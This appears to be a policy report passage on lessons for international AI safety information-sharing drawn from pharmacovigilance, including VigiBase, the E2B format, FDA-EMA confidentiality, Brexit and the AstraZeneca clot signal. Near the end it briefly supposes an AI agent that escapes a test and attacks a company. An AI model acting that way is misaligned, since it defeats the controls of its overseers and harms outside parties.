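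An evaluation of a model's abilities differs from a report of a software flaw. If a test shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, there may be nothing to patch, because the developer built the model to be good at such work. As in Ding's model, competitors also learn from the warning that the developer is ahead, and the warning may even attract customers. The result can stay commercially sensitive for as long as the model is near the front of the field. In the earlier models of sharing, this means that the sender's loss from sharing does not fall to almost nothing after a few weeks, as it usually does with a patched flaw.

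Jailbreaks fall somewhere in between. A developer that hosts its own model can block a technique for every user without help from allied governments, which weakens the case for telling them. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can't withdraw every copy, and foreign governments may need the details to protect themselves. In both cases, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, so reporting it could help a competitor and also make that competitor's product safer.

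Sharing is also more mutual in cybersecurity than in AI. Companies and researchers in every allied country find software flaws, and most countries use much the same products, so each has findings to share and is exposed to flaws found elsewhere. Few allies have comparable results from their own AI models to offer the United States.

The December discovery resembles both kinds of information. Governments need to replace the affected encryption, as they would faulty software, though that can take years. The warning also showed that AI companies' models had become good enough to find the weakness, which is closer to an evaluation result. The United States passed the warning to the NCSC, an arm of Britain's signals-intelligence agency, through a channel that long predates the AI race. Whitehouse did not mention AISI, which is part of a civilian ministry and tests the models that might make the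 next discovery.

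## Evidence from the monitoring of medicines

Countries compete for drug companies and factories much as they now compete for AI laboratories, yet their medicines regulators have exchanged reports of harm since 1968. Pharmacovigilance is the collection and analysis of such reports once a medicine is on sale. Brexit, a dispute over vaccine exports and the American departure from the World Health Organization (WHO) have recently tested this exchange, and they can show which parts of it fail under political strain.

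### How a report reaches Uppsala

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The company withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked it to the defects, but Canadian pharmacies went on selling it until March 1962 and Japanese ones for months after that. In 1968 the WHO started a pilot scheme in Virginia in which ten countries pooled reports of suspected drug reactions. The scheme's database, VigiBase, moved to Uppsala, Sweden, in 1978.

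Suppose a patient in Lyon develops liver damage after taking a new drug. Her doctor can report it to the French regulator or to the manufacturer, and only has to suspect that the drug caused the damage. EU law requires a manufacturer that hears of a serious reaction to report it within 15 days. National centres review the reports they receive and pass them to Uppsala, according to *Adverse Event Reporting with Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Older Patients*. Reports from EU countries go through a European database, EudraVigilance, instead. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has regularly forwarded them to VigiBase since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. EU law requires the agency to do this.

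According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, member countries should send reports at least every quarter. In return, they can search the whole database, and they hear informally about possible dangers from the centre or each other. This is a better bargain than the one in the repeated game between governments, because a country that sends its own reports gains access to everyone else's.

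VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). South Korea, which has a large and ambitious drug industry, was the second-largest contributor in 2023–25, with 12.3 per cent of reports, according to *Global Pharmacovigilance* (Romanov, Baidikova and colleagues, 2026). Russia and China also contribute. Countries can evidently exchange large numbers of harm reports despite commercial competition and even open hostility. The totals can't show whether a country holds back the reports that would hurt its own companies most.

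Comparing national databases with VigiBase does not settle that either. Panajotovikj and Mestres found matches in VigiBase for more than half of the reports in the main American drug database, but 92.4 per cent of reports in the Japanese one matched nothing in the other databases they studied. The researchers may have missed many reports that Japan did send, because they had to match reports by details such as age, drug and reaction, and the published Japanese records give ages only by decade.

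### A common format and a small calculation

In 1990 regulators and drug-industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to align their technical rules. Its standard for electronic reports of drug reactions, E2B, followed in 1997. Every piece of information has a fixed place. The patient's sex, for example, goes in field D.5. The reaction gets a code from a shared medical dictionary, so a Korean and a French report of the same liver problem use the same term. Each case also has a worldwide identification number, which AI incident reports lack.

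The companies behind this format were direct competitors from rival countries. They still wanted it, because a company selling in three markets would otherwise have had to prepare the same report three ways. CAISI has a similar commercial reason to spread American methods of testing AI.

Computers can search coded reports for a signal, meaning a hint that a drug may cause a reaction and deserves investigation. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), compares how often a reaction appears among reports about one drug and among reports about others. Peixoto, in *OFFSIDES and TWOSIDES drug side effects and interactions (FAERS)*, gives the formula as

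PRR = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction, and b is the number that don't. The letters c and d are the same counts for the comparison drugs.

Suppose a country has 200 reports about a new drug, two of which mention a rare clot. It also has 100,000 reports about other drugs, 300 of which mention the clot. The clot appears in 1 per cent of the new drug's reports and 0.3 per cent of the others, so the PRR is about 3.3. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a signal only if there are at least five reports of the reaction with the drug and the lower end of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 1. The table shows the effect of adding reports from other countries with identical figures.

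| Countries pooling reports | Clot reports with the drug | PRR | 95 per cent interval | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 of 200 | 3.3 | 0.8 to 13.3 | No |
| Two | 4 of 400 | 3.3 | 1.3 to 8.9 | No, too few reports |
| Three | 6 of 600 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.4 | Yes |

If one of the three countries stopped sharing, the signal would disappear, and the other two could not know what they had missed.

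A signal is weak evidence by itself. About 1.2 million combinations of drug and reaction in VigiBase pass this test, roughly one in six of those on record, and many have explanations other than the drug causing the reaction. The patients who take the drug may already be sicker than others, or a news story may have prompted people to report. The reports also omit how many people took the drug without harm, so a regulator can't calculate the risk from the reports alone.

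### Trade secrets between Washington and Brussels

Besides reaction reports, American and European regulators send each other inspection reports on drug factories, which may describe secret manufacturing processes, and discuss unannounced decisions. Since 2014 their drug-safety staff have held monthly calls, with Canadian and Japanese regulators as observers. AI testing institutes would need much the same kind of exchange to discuss an unreleased model.

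The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU set up their first confidentiality arrangements in 2003. For the next 14 years, the European side sent complete inspection reports, while the FDA removed trade secrets from its own unless the company concerned agreed to their release, according to FDAnews' *FDA, EMA Agree to Expanded Sharing of Inspection Information* (2017).

Federal law limited what the FDA could send to foreign regulators. The agency's rule covered trade secrets whoever owned them, so it also protected a European company whose factory the FDA had inspected, though an outsider might have taken the rule for American protectionism. Congress relaxed the law in 2012, and the FDA signed a new commitment with the EMA and the European Commission in August 2017. *Another Brick in the Wall* (Schwartz, 2017) links the commitment to an agreement that March to rely on each other's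 inspections, which revised a 1998 arrangement.

Even then, the FDA needed a separate confidentiality agreement with each EU country before it could send that country unredacted reports (Brennan, 2017, *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*). The FDA finished recognising the inspectors of all 28 member states in July 2019. Full exchange therefore took 14 years to agree and almost two more to put into practice, although the governments had wanted to rely on each other's inspections since 1998.

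The safeguards are fairly simple. In its written promise to the FDA, the EMA accepts that it may receive trade secrets, personal information and "internal, pre-decisional information", and agrees to withhold them from the public under an exemption in EU transparency law. The 2017 text, which the FDA also publishes, lets the EMA and the Commission pass trade secrets on to national regulators in the EU. They must tell the FDA promptly and warn the recipients that the information is secret.

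The 2017 text creates no rights or obligations under international law. It has force because each side has a domestic law allowing it to protect the other's secrets, and because each would lose future information if it broke its promise. The game-theory argument about repeated exchange fits this relationship quite well.

### Britain outside the European database

British regulators lost access to the EudraVigilance database when the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. Companies still had to enter cases in the database that they learned of from the British authorities, according to Freyr's *Pharmacovigilance, Incl. Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance and Post-Marketing Authorisation Procedures*.

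The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, replaced some of the data it had lost after Brexit by requiring companies to report to it every reaction in the United Kingdom and every serious reaction from abroad (Freyr's *Key Changes in the Pharmacovigilance Requirements for UK MA/MAH after Brexit*). Companies also had to report to EudraVigilance for products sold in Northern Ireland, where EU medicines rules still applied.

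Before 2021 the MHRA could look up the patient from Lyon in EudraVigilance. Afterwards it would learn of her from the manufacturer, or from VigiBase once the EMA had forwarded the case. Either route can work, but each adds a step. The MHRA also no longer had a seat on the European committee that discussed what such cases meant. Pink Sheet's *UK MHRA On ‘Steep Learning Curve’ For Post-Brexit Safety Reporting* reports that the agency later changed its requirements to make sure the information arrived in time. Nobody seems to have measured how much later British officials learned of European cases.

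The MHRA also joined Project Orbis and the Access Consortium, two schemes for sharing regulatory work, to make up for the work it could no longer share with EU countries, RAPS reported. Both deal mainly with assessing new medicines, so they were not substitutes for a database of adverse drug reactions.

Industrial rivalry explains little of this loss. EU law reserved full access for EU institutions and member states, and Britain was no longer a member. Switzerland, home to two of the world's largest drug companies, lacks that access, but so does every non-EU country with no drug industry. But Brexit showed that an exchange that depends on membership of a political body can end overnight for reasons unrelated to safety. The duties on companies survived because Britain could write them into its own law.

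### Vaccine exports and the clotting signal

Weeks after losing access, Britain was quarrelling with the EU over vaccines. AstraZeneca had told the EU it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, while supplies to Britain continued. During the dispute, the EMA and the MHRA both examined reports of a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine.

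| Date in 2021 | Export dispute | EMA | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | The EU adopts a system of export permits | Recommends approval of the vaccine | Had approved it on 30 December |
| 4 March | News breaks that Italy has blocked about 250,000 doses bound for Australia | | |
| 17–18 March | The Commission threatens tougher limits | Finds a possible link to rare clots; still supports the vaccine | Investigates five cases of a rare brain clot; still supports the vaccine |
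| 24 March | The EU tightens the permit system | | |
| 7 April | | Lists the clots as a very rare side effect | Calls the evidence of a link stronger |

The EMA and the MHRA published their main findings on the same days, 18 March and 7 April. Both still thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. In March the EMA said it had worked closely with the MHRA, which by then had data on about 11 million doses. The export dispute therefore did not stop the two agencies from talking or visibly delay either one's findings.

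Their figures were similar as well. The EMA examined 86 cases of unusual clots reported by 22 March, or 3.4 per million recipients, when about 25 million people had received the vaccine. The MHRA counted 79 cases by 31 March, or 3.9 per million doses, after 20.2 million doses. But the agencies used different dates and definitions, and the European figures included British cases, so one count does not independently confirm the other.

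The dates could also have matched even if the two agencies shared very little privately. German and Norwegian doctors had described the condition publicly in March, and both agencies were under great pressure to respond. Nobody has published the full correspondence between them.

Governments adopted different policies even though the regulators agreed on the evidence. On 7 April British advisers recommended that people under 30 receive a different vaccine where possible, while the EMA set no age limit. Germany had already restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over, and Denmark later dropped it. Infection rates and the supply of other vaccines differed between countries, so the same risk could justify different choices. Allied AI institutes could likewise agree about a model's dangers while their governments disagreed about its release, and that disagreement would not mean that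 anyone had withheld information.

The episode is good evidence that regulators can cooperate during a trade dispute, but it tests industrial rivalry less directly. Europe and Britain were fighting over scarce vaccine doses, which AstraZeneca had promised to sell at no profit during the pandemic. A government with a closed AI model to protect could have a stronger commercial reason to withhold safety information.

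### American reports after the WHO exit

The US withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to the organisation's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its members. The United States had already stopped funding the WHO and recalled US staff. According to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026), the United States would from then on deal with the WHO only to complete the withdrawal, and would work with individual countries instead.

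Read literally, that policy would end American reports to VigiBase. But a separate, self-funded Swedish foundation, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, runs the database under an agreement between the WHO and the Swedish government. An American agency could keep sending reports to the centre without paying the WHO or posting staff to it. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the reports continue.

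Two studies of individual drugs offer hints. Resmetirom, a liver drug, went on sale in the United States in 2024, well before its European approval in August 2025. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events* found 1,417 reports in the WHO's public data up to 30 May 2026, and 1,409 in the FDA's up to the end of March. If American reports to the WHO had stopped in January, its total would probably be lower than the FDA's. However, the FDA figure covers only reports that name resmetirom as the main suspect, and new European reports could have made up for missing American ones.

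The second study, *Neurological and systemic adverse event reporting patterns for lecanemab*, concerns a drug for Alzheimer's disease. VigiBase received 994 reports about the drug between 1 January and 13 September 2026, compared with 1,102 in the whole of 2025, so the daily rate rose by almost 30 per cent. A sudden loss of American reports should have lowered the rate, unless use of the drug was growing quickly elsewhere. Neither set of figures separates American reports from others, so they can only suggest that American reports kept arriving.

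Romanov and colleagues calculate that the United States supplied 43.8 per cent of new reports in VigiBase in 2017–19, 38.0 per cent in 2020–22 and 29.3 per cent in 2023–25, all before the exit. The share fell mostly because reports from other countries rose from about 4.2 million in the first period to 7.3 million in the last. American reports fell only from about 3.2 million to 3.0 million. If they stopped, VigiBase would still lose nearly three in ten of its new reports, and a larger proportion for drugs that companies launch first in the United States.

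Other countries would have a partial substitute in the FDA's public data. The FDA has published its drug-reaction data daily since August 2025, Ophthalmology Management reported. In March 2026 the agency announced a single public platform for reports about drugs, vaccines and several other products, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Anyone can copy these data, as they can the CVE catalogue of software flaws, but the public records omit the written account of each case, which investigators often need.

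The wider WHO programme has continued with fewer people. Its department for regulating medical products, which includes the pharmacovigilance team, lost 35 experienced staff during the upheaval of 2025, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Countries still want to belong, and PAHO's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* describes how Belize, which had been an associate member since 2020, worked for years to qualify.

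### Patient privacy

A useful report of a drug reaction includes the patient's age, illnesses and other medicines, which may be enough to identify someone with a rare disease. EU privacy law treats health data as especially sensitive, but it lists the safety of medicines among the public-health purposes that can justify using such data, so regulators do not have to ask each patient for consent.

They reduce the remaining risk by limiting what each recipient can see. EU regulators have full access to EudraVigilance, for example, while companies, academics, the Uppsala centre and the public get different selections of fields. The current version of E2B also has a code for information the sender holds but has masked for privacy. A regulator who sees this code in place of a patient's initials knows that the sender has them, and can ask for them if two reports might describe the same person.

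Masking personal details makes it harder for regulators to spot duplicate reports. Four copies of one case can look like four cases, which in the worked example would be nearly enough to produce a false signal. Yet the available figures do not show that European privacy law has stripped reports of these details. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the share of VigiBase reports giving the patient's age barely changed, from 75.7 per cent before 2015 to 73.8 per cent afterwards. The steepest fall, from 90.2 to 75.0 per cent, was in the American vaccine database, and European law is unlikely to have caused it. However, the EU's privacy rules took effect only in 2018, so a comparison around 2015 could hide a smaller effect.

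Medical research without such a well-prepared route fared worse. When the rules took effect, a Finnish institute stopped sending data from a long-running diabetes study to the US National Institutes of Health, partly because the agency could not accept the standard European contract terms. CAISI, another US government body, could face the same difficulty if it requested users' conversations from Europe. An explicit public-safety purpose in law, together with graded access, would help more than asking institutes to negotiate each transfer.

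### What AI could copy

The legal duty on companies is probably the feature most worth copying. A medicines regulator can require a company to report serious reactions that happened in other countries, so it doesn't depend entirely on foreign governments to pass them on. That duty preserved part of Britain's information after Brexit. Britain could also require any developer selling a model there to report serious incidents anywhere in the world, though some might leave the market instead, as they might with compulsory testing.

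Medicines law also covers products before they go on sale. In EU clinical trials, a sponsor normally has seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that it suspects the drug caused. A comparable rule for AI would close the AI Act's gap on unreleased models that harm outsiders during tests. It would not by itself give allies the results of tests in which nothing went wrong.

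A common format would help with some AI failures more than others. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in many countries, standard reports could reveal a pattern that no country could see alone. Those sharing reports would first have to agree on the codes and on whether two versions of a model count as the same product. An agent that escapes a test and attacks a company is more like an air crash. There may be only one such case, and a full account of its causes would be more useful than a ratio.

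Protected channels need a basis in domestic law. British freedom-of-information law exempts information that a foreign state has supplied in confidence, so AISI could make a promise of confidentiality much like the EMA's if the EU were willing to treat AISI as a regulator. The long delay over factory inspections suggests that legal work should start before an emergency, and that a one-sided flow of information can last for years even when no one intends to favour domestic companies.

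The experience of medicines regulators weakens the case for keeping safety bodies apart from industry ministries. The FDA and the MHRA both belong to health departments. But when the EMA began its confidential exchange with the FDA in 2003, it answered to the part of the European Commission responsible for industry, and it moved to the health side only in 2010. Drug companies' fees also pay for most of its budget. Separation may make warnings more credible, especially when they hurt a domestic company, but regulators exchanged confidential information without it. CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not rule out a working exchange.

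Unlike AISI and CAISI, medicines regulators also decide whether a company may sell its product, so a manufacturer that hides adverse reactions risks losing an entire market.

#### Reports that nobody sends

Even this mature system misses most adverse drug reactions. In a 2006 review of 37 studies of under-reporting, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that 94 per cent of adverse reactions went unreported in the median study. Doctors report serious reactions more often than mild ones, but they still leave many serious ones unreported. When a country shares no reports of harm from a drug, it is usually because it received none rather than because it decided to hide them.

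People in the field disagree about why adverse drug reactions are underreported. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, blames a lack of time in hospitals and complicated paperwork. According to Drug Safety Matters' *#49 Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann thinks campaigns for better reporting fail because they do nothing for the patient in front of the doctor. He would build reporting into the medical record that doctors already use for treatment.

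AI developers could do this more easily, since their systems can record what a model did without anyone filling in a form. But logs alone are not enough, because developers still have to search them. Anthropic discovered one incident seven months after it happened. Like Hoffmann's doctors, an engineer trying to fix a model may also see little benefit in writing to a regulator.

The medicines system took decades to reach even this point. Seven years passed between thalidomide's withdrawal and the ten-country pilot, and another 29 before the common electronic format. Governments can adapt the forms and legal wording for AI much faster, but trust between the people using them may take longer to build. Regulators also usually have decades to learn about a new drug while it is on sale, whereas developers now replace their leading AI models within months.
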